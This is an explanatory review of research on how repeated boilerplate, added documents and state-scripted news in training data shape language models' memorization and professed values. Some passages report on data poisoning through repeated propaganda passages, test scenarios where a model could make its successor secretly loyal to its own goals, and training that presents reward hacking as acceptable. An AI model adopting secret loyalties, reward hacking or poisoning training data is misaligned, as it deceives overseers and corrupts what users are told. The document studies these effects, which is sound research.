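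The second model in this experiment was trained on a different task, predicting a missing middle section from the text on both sides. Each copy of an excerpt had its gap in a different place, so the model never practised exactly the same prediction twice. It memorized more slowly at first, but its recall rose steadily and overtook the standard model's at 128 copies. Even after 128 exposures, recall almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the text before the gap with an unrelated passage.

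### Near-copies count, and paraphrases count for less

Organizations usually change a few words when they copy a policy, so near-copies matter more here than exact ones. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured the effect of near-copies in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens and further trained four existing models on data that contained a passage and altered versions of it. They tested how well a model's predictions distinguished passages it had been trained on from passages it hadn't. By comparing the results with those for exact copies, they could express the effect of each altered version as a fraction of the effect of an exact copy.

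These are the values for one of the models, GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Altered version of the passage | Worth, as a fraction of an exact copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced with words that fit | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random words | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced with random words | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase written by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
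| Paraphrase written by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

The other three models gave similar results for replaced tokens. With a tenth of the tokens replaced, a copy was worth at least 0.60 in every model, and with half replaced, it was still worth 0.13 to 0.19.

A youth club that puts its own name in a template usually changes well under a tenth of the tokens. If these values hold for larger numbers of copies, 100 clubs' versions of the same paragraph would increase memorization at least as much as 60 exact copies. Versions that a deduplication program misses, such as a stock paragraph on two otherwise different pages, would still contribute to memorization.

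Shilov and colleagues also looked for near-copies in SlimPajama, a deduplicated version of RedPajama. They chose 100 sequences that each appeared about 1,000 times. From 5% of the collection, they estimated that each had on average around 4,000 further versions within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Because these sequences were so heavily repeated, the figures don't describe typical text. But stock clauses are heavily repeated too, and their near-copies together probably matter more than the exact copies.

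Meaning had surprisingly little effect on memorization. A passage with 15 random words in it, which would make poor sense to a reader, increased memorization more than a fluent paraphrase did. GPT-4o's paraphrases also increased it more than Llama's, apparently mainly because they kept more of the original words, an average of about 73 of the 100 tokens compared with 37 for Llama's.

However, this experiment measured memory for the original wording, which paraphrases naturally help less with. The evidence suggests that paraphrases do help a model learn knowledge it can use in a new context.

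### Memorizing in place of generalizing

Heavy repetition can make a model worse at other things. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on data that was 90% unique text and 10% repeats of a small sample. When the sample was 0.1% of the data and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text about as well as a model half its size. Repeating the sample only a few times, or a very large number of times, did little harm. The damage peaked in between, around the point where the model could memorize the sample, and the team suspected that memorizing it used up much of the model's capacity.

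The repeats especially damaged models' ability to notice that a passage in the prompt is repeating and continue it. When 3% of the training text was repeated, at the most harmful number of repeats, models did this only as well as models a third their size, although their predictions overall were only slightly worse. Induction heads, the circuits that normally do this copying, were also weaker. Memorization seems to have partly replaced this way of copying, which works on any text.

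More recently, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) examined what happens when developers train on a whole dataset several times. The models kept learning from repeated tokens, but they also overfit, and the harm from overfitting grew faster than the number of repeats. This harm rose more steeply in larger models.

Boilerplate probably does not damage models on this scale. Legal notices made up 0.6% of the web text that Wettig and colleagues sorted, and most of them are not copies of one another. The passages in the Hubble experiment made up 0.08% of the smaller collection and caused no measurable loss of ability. But a model trained often enough on the same string can reduce its loss by storing the string, which leaves less training pressure to learn anything more general from it.

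### From reciting a clause to using it

A model can recite a clause without endorsing it, and none of these experiments asked models about their values. Several did test whether models could use memorized facts or traits to answer questions in a different form.

Wei and colleagues inserted conversations into training data and gave each speaker a character description that the models never saw. In one conversation, the speaker says they hate dancing to country music, and their description says that country music makes them cringe. The models memorized the conversations but inferred little from them about what the speakers were like. Given a username and ten descriptions, they picked the right description about as often as chance. They did somewhat better when given a description and asked which username it belonged to. On that test, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 34% accuracy for conversations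 it had seen 64 times, compared with 10% by chance.

A code of conduct names its values openly, which makes it an easier case because a model doesn't have to infer them. But the model would also have to apply statements about a company to itself, which makes the case harder.

In the most informative experiment on this step, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023, *Physics of Language Models*) generated six-sentence biographies of 100,000 made-up people, with facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained small models on the biographies alone, then trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people. Finally, they asked the models the same kinds of questions about the other half, which the models could answer only by drawing on the biographies.

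| Biographies in training | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One version per person, always in the same order | 9.7% |
| Five versions in different words, in the same order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five versions in different words, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Models trained on a single version of each biography predicted the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy when they read the biography, so they had memorized it. They still couldn't answer questions about it. A larger model that saw each biography 1,350 times also failed. The only partial success was on questions about the birth date, which always came straight after the person's name, with 33% answered correctly.

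To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on a single version of each biography, a classifier could identify the employer only at the words just before it. The model had stored the employer as what follows that person's birth date, birthplace, university and major. When the model had trained on five varied and reordered versions, a classifier could identify all six facts as soon as the name appeared. Because no fixed run of words came before each fact, the model had to attach it to the person.

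If the same holds for institutional text, 1,000 identical copies of a policy would mostly teach a model the policy's wording, while 1,000 pages making the same point in different words would teach it something it could apply in other contexts. The loose agreement among AI ethics guidelines may then influence the values models profess more than any template does.

In the reordering experiments, however, models learned more from identical sentences in changing surroundings than from new wording in a fixed order. Much boilerplate is repeated in changing surroundings. The promise to act "ethically and with integrity" appears in the middle of pages about car adverts, bathrooms and accountancy, so a model can't predict it from a fixed lead-in and may link it to what the pages have in common, an organization describing its commitments. Filling in different names in a template might have a similar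 but smaller effect, by teaching the model that the sentence suits any organization. A model would therefore use a stock sentence from varied pages in more contexts than a whole policy that sites copy intact, though no one has tested this for statements of values.

Identical copies may have more effect on the real web than in this experiment, for two reasons. First, when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions and answers into the original training instead of adding them afterwards, the models answered 86.6% correctly with only one version of each biography. Web data contains plenty of questions and answers, including pages where companies answer questions about their own ethics. Second, giving some people several varied biographies improved the models' answers about others who had only one. By analogy, the many essays and news stories that discuss honesty in their own words could help models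 use what they learn from the boilerplate about it.

The Hubble models, which trained mainly on ordinary web text, showed a smaller gap between copies and paraphrases. Wei and colleagues trained some versions on biographies that were paraphrased anew at each repeat. When the test supplied every other fact about a person, the 8-billion-parameter paraphrase model identified the missing one 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. When the test supplied only the name, the paraphrase model did better than the exact-copy model at high repeat counts. But this advantage depended on the test, and the smaller paraphrase model could not write out the facts at all.

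Varied wording makes it easier for a model to use what it was trained on, but doesn't guarantee that it can. Models trained on paraphrased exam questions, with the answers, scored no better than chance on the original questions. In a separate test, models that had memorized multiple-choice questions did worse on them in a fill-in-the-blank format than on questions they had never seen.

All of these tests had right answers, and their results may not apply to values. The biographies of invented people had no competing accounts, whereas a model's training data contains many views on honesty, and boilerplate is only one influence among them.

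## Training experiments: whether added documents change the positions a model states

Adding documents to a model's training data can change what the model says it would do. In the largest experiment, adding about 1% more text cut the share of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. But that text covered the same situations as most of the test questions, and it came in millions of different versions, whereas boilerplate repeats the same wording. When another team repeated 40 short passages many times, the models' preferences shifted strongly during pretraining, but ordinary post-training removed most of the shift. No published experiment appears to have varied the number of copies of an ethics text and measured the effect on the values a model professes.

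### Why researchers retrain models, and what it costs

A chatbot that answers ethical questions in the language of a code of conduct may have learned that language from codes of conduct, from news stories that quote them, or from the people who rated its answers. Comparing existing chatbots can't separate these causes, because models from different companies differ in so many ways. Researchers can separate the causes by training two versions of a model on data that differs only in the documents they want to test. Apart from random variation, any difference in the answers then comes from those documents.

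Training models from scratch is expensive. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an AI chip, or more than eight days on 100 of them. The team could afford only one run of each version, so they couldn't measure how much two runs on the same data would differ by chance.

Another method, which takes less compute, is to continue pretraining an existing model on the added documents. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this to two small models, using left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media posts. They then gave the models the political compass test, a questionnaire on social and economic issues. The models' answers generally moved towards the politics of the added text, but most of the shifts were small.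 The next section covers a newer experiment of this kind that used Chinese state news.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained on them learns to predict that it will behave the same way. They trained four versions of their model on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens that included higher-quality material. One version used the text unchanged. For another, they used a keyword filter to remove text about AI, about 9% of the data. The other two had extra documents, about 1% of the tokens, which showed AI systems behaving well in one version and badly in the other.

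The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make it either share the developers' goals or be secretly loyal to the model's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the team had other language models write documents about similar situations, about 2,800 per question for each kind of behaviour. The documents included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents.

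The table gives the share of answers that chose the harmful action. The last column is for the questions with matching documents, asked again after post-training and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without | With matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
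| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it extended to situations they didn't describe. The evidence that the negative documents did harm is weaker. A model that guessed would choose the harmful action half the time, so the rise in harmful choices from 45% to 51% could mean little more than a move towards guessing. The rate didn't rise on the questions without matching documents.

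The timing of the documents changed these results. Tice and colleagues also trained versions that saw the extra documents only in a short final stage, with less than a tenth as much extra text. Before post-training, the positive documents cut harmful choices to 0.9% in these versions, and the negative ones raised them to 74%, a rate too high to come from guessing. Experiments that add documents to a finished model therefore probably overstate the effect of the same amount of text scattered through pretraining, as boilerplate is.

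After post-training, the model that had read negative documents throughout pretraining chose the harmful action less often than the model trained on ordinary text, 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, which is the effect Bowman described. But when the negative documents came only at the end of pretraining, the post-trained model still chose the harmful action more often than the ordinary one, at 43%. So even when a text clearly affects the base model, we can't assume that it moves the finished chatbot towards the position it expresses.

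The gap between 34% and 9% also depends on the team's post-training, which focused on toxic or dangerous requests and not on AI systems that deceive their developers. On the same test, OLMo 2, an open model of similar size trained without the extra documents, chose the harmful action only 8% of the time. Its data and training differed in many ways, but its score shows that a model can state the same positions without those documents.

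### How closely this resembles boilerplate

The amount of added text is realistic, given how much institutional text remains after data cleaning, but its form is less realistic. The 2,800 documents for each question expressed the same message in different words, so the experiment tests the effects of volume and consistency, not verbatim repetition. The closest real counterpart to these documents is probably the many separately written pages that name the same values.

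The documents also matched the test unusually well, since the team generated them from the test questions. Two further results suggest that this mattered. Adding fiction in which AI characters behave admirably, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, had much less effect than adding the documents about specific dilemmas. On a standard personality test, the positive documents made little difference to traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. A code of conduct states general commitments and rarely works through a dilemma, so it too might have little effect on unrelated questions.

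Tice and colleagues also suggest that the stories had a weak effect because most of their words are about plot and scenery. In boilerplate, by contrast, nearly every sentence of a policy's opening is about the values the organization claims. We can't tell from the experiment whether this explanation or the earlier one is right, and the two lead to opposite expectations about boilerplate.

The test measures something close to professed values, because the model only picks a lettered answer about an imaginary situation and nothing happens as a result. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for realistic tests, such as long tasks with software tools.

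### From a description to an answer

A policy describes how an organization behaves, but a chatbot has to produce its own answers. Earlier experiments tested whether models can act on descriptions of behavior in their training data. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers trained models on descriptions of imaginary chatbots, such as one that answers in German, without any example conversations. When later prompted to respond as that chatbot, the model could answer in German even though the prompt didn't mention the language. This worked only when the training data described each chatbot in many wordings, which fits the finding that models struggle to use facts they have seen worded only one way.

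*Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) also found that general statements changed models' predictions, even when the examples in the training data conflicted with those statements. But the changes were small and grew surprisingly little between models with 330 million and 175 billion parameters.

With more text, the effects can be much larger. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 documents for each of 24 false claims. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is about 350°F). The model applied this claim when it wrote code for a smart oven, and it generally defended the false claims when another model argued against them. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were easier to dislodge.

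In this experiment, models were better at applying a claim to related tasks after training on varied documents than after training on paraphrases of one description. A thousand adapted copies of a policy are closer to the paraphrases, while guidance notes, news reports and training manuals that make the same point are closer to the varied documents. The team also put a marker at the start of every false document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these steps, the model kept bringing up the false claim in answers to unrelated questions. Boilerplate also has a recognizable format and sits among ordinary pages, so a model might likewise keep it out of most conversations but still draw on it when a question is relevant, as the model in this experiment did with the oven.

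A model would also have to connect an organization's values with itself. Policies often use the first person ("we are committed to"), which might help it do so. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that models can pick up a belief from sentences in which a speaker reacts to events. The training sentences varied in how easily a reader could infer the belief, but even the harder half gave some clue to it. The finding makes it more plausible that a model could learn an outlook from "we" statements, though a company's "we" refers to its staff and directors, not a chatbot.

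### Documents that read like policies

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, came closest to testing institutional prose. They used a language model to generate roughly 2,500 documents in favour of animal welfare, including policy memos, regulatory guidance, training manuals and best practice guides. A template supplied stock phrases, so documents on different subjects repeated lines such as "welfare considerations are increasingly recognized as fundamental to optimal outcomes". The documents presented concern for welfare as something competent institutions already practise, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. Corporate ethics pages similarly present integrity as part of good business.

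The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these documents and asked it 26 questions, such as how a city should move a colony of foxes out of a park. Another language model graded the answers on points such as whether they considered the animals' interests and offered less harmful options. The Llama model scored 77%. A version trained on pro-animal questions and answers scored 40%, but it was trained on only about 1/27 as many tokens, so the gap doesn't show that documents teach values better than conversations.

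The gap between the two versions closed quickly when the team trained both on unrelated questions and answers. The scores were 48% and 42% after 2,500 examples, and 52% and just under 52% after 5,000. Both versions had learned from pro-animal text, so the near-equal scores don't show that the documents' influence had vanished. In a separate test, Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared the animal documents with documents about urban density that they had produced in the same way. After about 5,000 unrelated examples, the model trained on the animal documents scored 56%, and the model trained on the urban density documents scored 45%. This also makes it less likely that the animal documents raised scores just by teaching the model to write like a careful report.

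Like the documents that worked in the biography experiments, these repeat fixed sentences in changing surroundings. However, Brazilek and Tidmarsh didn't train a model without the repeated phrases, so we can't tell whether repetition contributed anything.

They tested whether it matters whom the documents describe. One set of 5,400 documents reported that AI assistants naturally develop empathy for animals, while another praised animal welfare without mentioning AI. The set about AI assistants made the model noticeably more compassionate. Tice's documents were also about AI systems. This is a reason to doubt that a council's whistleblowing policy has much influence on how a chatbot describes itself. Pages where AI companies describe their models' values are a more likely influence, even though there are far fewer of them.

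Brazilek and Tidmarsh also say that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective, but give no figures. Slocum and colleagues found that the credibility of the institutions named in their documents made little difference. They studied facts, and authority might affect a model differently when the subject is values, but there is little evidence so far that text gains influence from an official source.

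### Endorsing a rule without following it

Added documents seem to change what models endorse more reliably than how they act. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. A charter requires the clerks to share out the work fairly among qualified crews and does not mention cost. The team trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of varied documents about the charter. They then trained it on 8,192 example decisions in which the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest.

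When the charter and the price pointed to different crews, this model followed the charter 90% of the time. The team then repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with decisions that put profit first. The resulting model followed the charter 13% of the time. Yet in conversation, the two models answered questions about the charter equally well, endorsed it about equally often and were similarly likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit.

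In another test, the team trained a smaller model by rewarding correct decisions instead of showing it examples. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning but still picked the cheaper crew. The team couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Reading about a rule can also make a model more likely to follow it, even without example decisions. The charter had seven clauses, and in one test the example decisions covered only five. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that had never read about it. A 27-billion-parameter model improved less, from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when the team replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with descriptions. Most codes of conduct consist of descriptions, so they may be a poor way to teach a model to act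 on a value, even if it learns to profess it.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar split between a model's stated views and its behaviour. Researchers trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking, meaning cheating on the test that scores a task, as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this view and kept it under hostile questioning and in debate. The researchers hoped the belief would let the model learn to cheat without becoming worse in other ways, but it became worse anyway.

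OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up Tice's experiment. According to Baines and colleagues, it found that the effects of added documents tended to disappear after models were trained to reason, and that the documents brought no clear improvement in more realistic tests. Leading chatbots now get much more reasoning training than Tice's models did, so their base models' leanings may have less effect on what they say.

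### Training in a value directly

Developers can also teach values during post-training. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) did this with eight models and 15 values, including honesty, privacy and humour. They selected existing pairs of answers to the same question in which only one answer expressed the chosen value, and trained the model to prefer that answer. They then had each model write about political issues and used another model to label the values in the text.

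Training a model to express one value often led it to express others. Models trained for honesty also expressed respect and transparency, and models trained for justice also expressed fairness. Training for any of the 15 values made models more validating towards users, and training for most of the desirable values made them refuse harmful requests more often. Models trained for creativity refused less often, even less than those trained for violence or deception. If values are linked like this, a text that repeats one value could also strengthen related ones.

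Which values appeared also depended on whether the model had been post-trained before the experiment. Arora and colleagues list the five most common values in the writing of models trained for each of the 15. For base models, "transparency" appears on one list and "accountability" on none. For models with some post-training, "transparency" appears on six lists and "accountability" on four. When the team tried to train deception into those models, the models expressed transparency and accountability more than any other values. This favours the rival explanation, that developers' choices in post-training account for the official tone. But the labels are broad, and an essay can discuss accountability without an official tone.

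### How many copies it takes

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the effect of repetition. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault, and repeated 40 of them in the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then checked how often the model gave a higher probability to the version of a statement that favoured the promoted company, using 20 new statements comparing the two companies. Models trained without the added passages did so a little over half the time.

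Graf and colleagues report the passages' share of the training data but not the number of copies. The passages were about 50 tokens long, so we can roughly estimate the number of copies from that share and the sizes of the training runs.

| Parameters | Share of training tokens | Estimated copies of each passage | Shift before post-training (percentage points) | Shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
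| 65 million | 0.001% | 13 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 130 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 140 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 260 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 1,300 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 1,400 | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 2,600 | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 26,000 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before post-training, the shift closely follows the number of copies, whatever the model's size. It grows until each passage has around 1,000 copies, then levels off at just under 20 points. The passages' share of the data seems to matter less. About 130 copies had a similar effect on the 65-million and 709-million-parameter models, although they made up ten times as large a share of the smaller model's data. Larger models learn from fewer copies, which may have offset the passages' smaller share of the data.

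If the same holds for ethics text, most of a stock clause's influence on a base model comes from its first several hundred copies. Deduplicating a clause from 20,000 copies to 2,000 would then change very little, while cutting it to 20 would remove most of the effect.

Post-training removed most of the shift, even though the post-training conversations contained none of the passages. Larger models kept less of it. The 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its largest shift, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept under 15%. These figures are for passages formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. When Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels to leave plain text, which is closer to how boilerplate appears, the largest model's shift was 18 points before post-training and zero afterwards.

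The documents in Tice's experiment had a much more durable effect. We would expect this if copies of a few passages change a model less deeply than millions of varied documents do. But Tice's models were at least five times as large, and the added text's share of the data was ten times Graf's highest, so variety may not explain the difference.

Brand preferences also had more room to shift than a value like honesty does. Graf's models started out almost neutral between the two companies, but most chatbots already endorse honesty, so more copies of a commitment to honesty can hardly make them endorse it more. The copies could still change how a model explains why honesty matters, for example by making it mention stakeholders' trust more often than what people owe each other.

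None of these experiments tested whether repeating a text has that effect. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) keeps repeated documents at 10% of the training data and varies only how often each one appears, but it measures how well the models predict text, not the values they profess.

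## The case of Chinese state-scripted news, followed from training data to answers

Waight, Yang and colleagues traced repeated official text from Chinese state news from training data to the answers of commercial chatbots in *State media control influences large language models*, a set of six studies published in *Nature* in 2026. They found official wording in 1.64% of the Chinese pages in an open training collection, and GPT and Claude models could complete some of it from memory. Further training on scripted news made an open model's answers more favourable to China's government, and commercial models gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English. The studies are good evidence that official text shifts models' answers, but they don't separate the effect of repeating a message from the effect of the message itself. Corporate boilerplate in English probably has a weaker effect,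 mainly because it competes with far more text from other sources.

### How official wording spreads

China's central government writes some news stories and directs newspapers to print them. Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping, and carries officially approved content.

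They compared these articles with 189 million Chinese pages in CulturaX, a collection of web text whose builders had already removed duplicates. They counted every five-word sequence in each document, then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 0 if the two share no sequences and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. For two pages of equal length in which no sequence repeats, this is the share of sequences they have in common. They counted a page as a match at 0.2 or above, so about a fifth of its text could be enough. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% involved copying, from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

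By this test, 3.1 million pages contained official wording. The share was much higher among pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on which one. Pages about football or the weather contained official wording at around the overall rate.

Deduplication could hardly have removed most of this text, because most of the matched pages contained passages of official wording among other material rather than reprinting an article. With FineWeb's settings, MinHash would flag two equally long pages that share a fifth of their runs of words as duplicates only about once in 3 million comparisons.

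Only 12% of the matched pages came from known government or Chinese news websites. That is probably an underestimate, because the team's list of such sites was incomplete. Still, the ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. Waight and colleagues think crawlers picked up some scripts from newspapers that had to print them, but that more of the overlap comes from standard official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet.

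A developer who excluded every government website would therefore keep most of the official wording. Corporate and regulatory boilerplate may spread similarly, through training courses, consultants' guides and news reports that quote it. If so, audits that count only company policy pages or .gov pages underestimate how much of it is in the training data.

The article also reports that the collection had about 12 times as many pages with official wording as pages with text from Chinese Wikipedia, when the team searched for copies of both in the same way. The ratio was about 41 when the team compared pages with official wording only to pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, but that comparison is less fair because it counts copies of official text on any site and leaves out copies of Wikipedia text elsewhere.

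### What commercial models can recite

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether their models could reproduce the official wording. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished the state articles from other pages, and 1,000 typical of other pages. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase. They counted a completion as memorized if less than 40% of the characters had to change to match the real ending.

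The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general web phrases. A stricter limit of 20% roughly halved these figures. The team chose common phrases because memorization rises with repetition, so the rates for official text as a whole would be much lower.

Commercial models have memorized some standard company wording as well as state text, at least in Chinese. The article's supplement lists six general web phrases that models had memorized, and all six are legal, copyright or compliance notices. A model exactly completed one notice in which the web portal Sina explains that it publishes an article to spread information and doesn't necessarily endorse the views in it.

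The notices were also far more common. In a 5% sample of the Chinese pages, the opening of a typical general web phrase appeared 3,469 times, compared with 89 times for a typical official phrase. The general phrases were also easier to guess, since 44% of their openings had only one continuation in the sample, compared with 6% of the official openings. The models still recalled the official phrases at least as often. Waight and colleagues' own counts are therefore evidence against their suggestion that greater repetition explains this recall. Companies' training data may contain a different mix from CulturaX, for instance because their filters remove notices and keep news.

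The team also tested longer passages, taking three sentences at random from each of 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day and giving the models the first half. Claude 3 Opus did best, completing 26 passages, or 0.4%. The passages that models completed included Xi's condolence messages to Russia after a plane fire and to Lebanon after the Beirut port explosion. The two messages share most of their wording, so a model that had learned the formula could complete either one without having seen it. These cases are therefore weak evidence that whole articles were in the training data, but they do suggest that models learn official templates well enough to fill them in.

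### Training a model on the scripts

To test whether official text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate versions on up to 64,000 examples of:

- scripted news
- unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length
- general Chinese web pages of similar length, without official wording.

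The researchers gave every version the same short post-training, mostly in English, and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o then judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to China. If the training had made no difference, each would be judged more favourable half the time.

After training on only 6,400 scripted examples, or at most 3.3 million tokens, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. This figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less often.

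The article gives each version's answers to some of the questions, here after 64,000 examples:

| Further training | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government | "To a certain extent"; they follow the law and are monitored |
| Scripted news | No, its socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy" | Yes, the government is "committed to providing a fair, open, and transparent electoral environment" |
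| Unscripted state news | No, it is "a unitary socialist state" with a hybrid political system | Yes, but there are problems, such as candidates needing government approval |
| General web pages | Yes, it is "an autocratic state" led by the Communist Party | Yes, voting is free and there is a multi-party system |

The model trained on scripts adopted a normative framing as well as a favourable conclusion, since "people's democracy" is the Communist Party's own idea of what democracy means. Its answer about elections reads almost like a company's ethics page. This is the kind of change we would expect if boilerplate influences professed values. But the team chose these single answers as illustrations, and the experiment measured favourability, not framing.

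The comparison with unscripted news shows that the scripts' effect didn't come only from training on more Chinese text, or on more state-controlled news on broadly similar topics. The other versions of the model were trained on such text and shifted less.

However, the comparison doesn't show that repetition caused the difference. A government is likely to script the stories it cares about most, and to make them more flattering than other coverage. Matching articles by topic couldn't correct for this, because the topics were as broad as "business and finance". The scripts were probably also more repetitive. Although the team removed duplicates from both sets of newspaper articles, 6,499 of the 41,517 scripted articles fell into 1,788 groups of related texts. The team never varied the number of copies of a script to separate the effect of repetition from that of content.

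The size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models. Llama 2 had learned little Chinese, so a few thousand documents could supply much of its knowledge of Chinese politics. The documents also came at the end of its pretraining, when text has more influence, as Tice and colleagues found with documents about AI. The team that ran the Llama 2 experiment repeated it on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, and reached the same conclusions.

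The effect shrank when the team translated the post-training examples into Chinese. This fits Graf and colleagues' finding that ordinary post-training can remove much of a shift, although here the model remained more favourable than the original. The effect was also weaker when the team asked the questions in English. Among the other languages they tried, it was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing systems share many tokens with simplified Chinese.

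### The same question in two languages

If a model draws mostly on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, official wording should affect its Chinese answers more than its English ones. Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated each pair of answers into a single language to hide which language each was written in, then asked nine research assistants to pick the more favourable one. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, when it was about another country.

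Other models, used as judges, rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Several models' answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States, so answers in Chinese are probably not just more polite about every government.

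The pattern also held for real users' questions. The team used 822 requests about Xi or the Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. On the ChatGPT requests, the Chinese answer was more favourable about 75% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet and 68% for GPT-4o, according to the summary *State Media Influences LLM Responses*. In a wider sample of Chinese-language political requests to ChatGPT, half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document, so people may pass on official framing in their own writing.

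The gap between languages could have other causes. Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China even without state influence, and post-training may differ between languages. Censorship is a particularly important alternative. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team's article in Good Authority, explains that a ban on critical reporting leaves less criticism in the training data. A model could then give more favourable answers even if no official sentence appeared twice. The Chinese government removes criticism as well as spreading its own text, whereas a company that publishes a code of conduct can't remove the articles accusing it of hypocrisy.

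A government's speech laws can also affect what models refuse to write. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write political criticism. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’...*, the models refused an average of 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticize the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, it nearly always mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in its reasoning. These refusals look more like caution about the law than agreement with official views. A model might similarly follow a regulation without adopting the regulator's language.

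### Media freedom in 37 countries

The last of the six studies tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, because a country's own media would then probably supply much of the text about its politics in that language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the local language, then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

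Local-language answers tended to be more favourable for countries with less press freedom. *State Media Influences LLM Responses* reports that Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answer was the more favourable one 75% of the time for countries with the least press freedom and 54% of the time for those with the most. The trend didn't appear when the team asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it isn't explained by answers in those languages being more positive in general. But countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and the authors call this result correlational.

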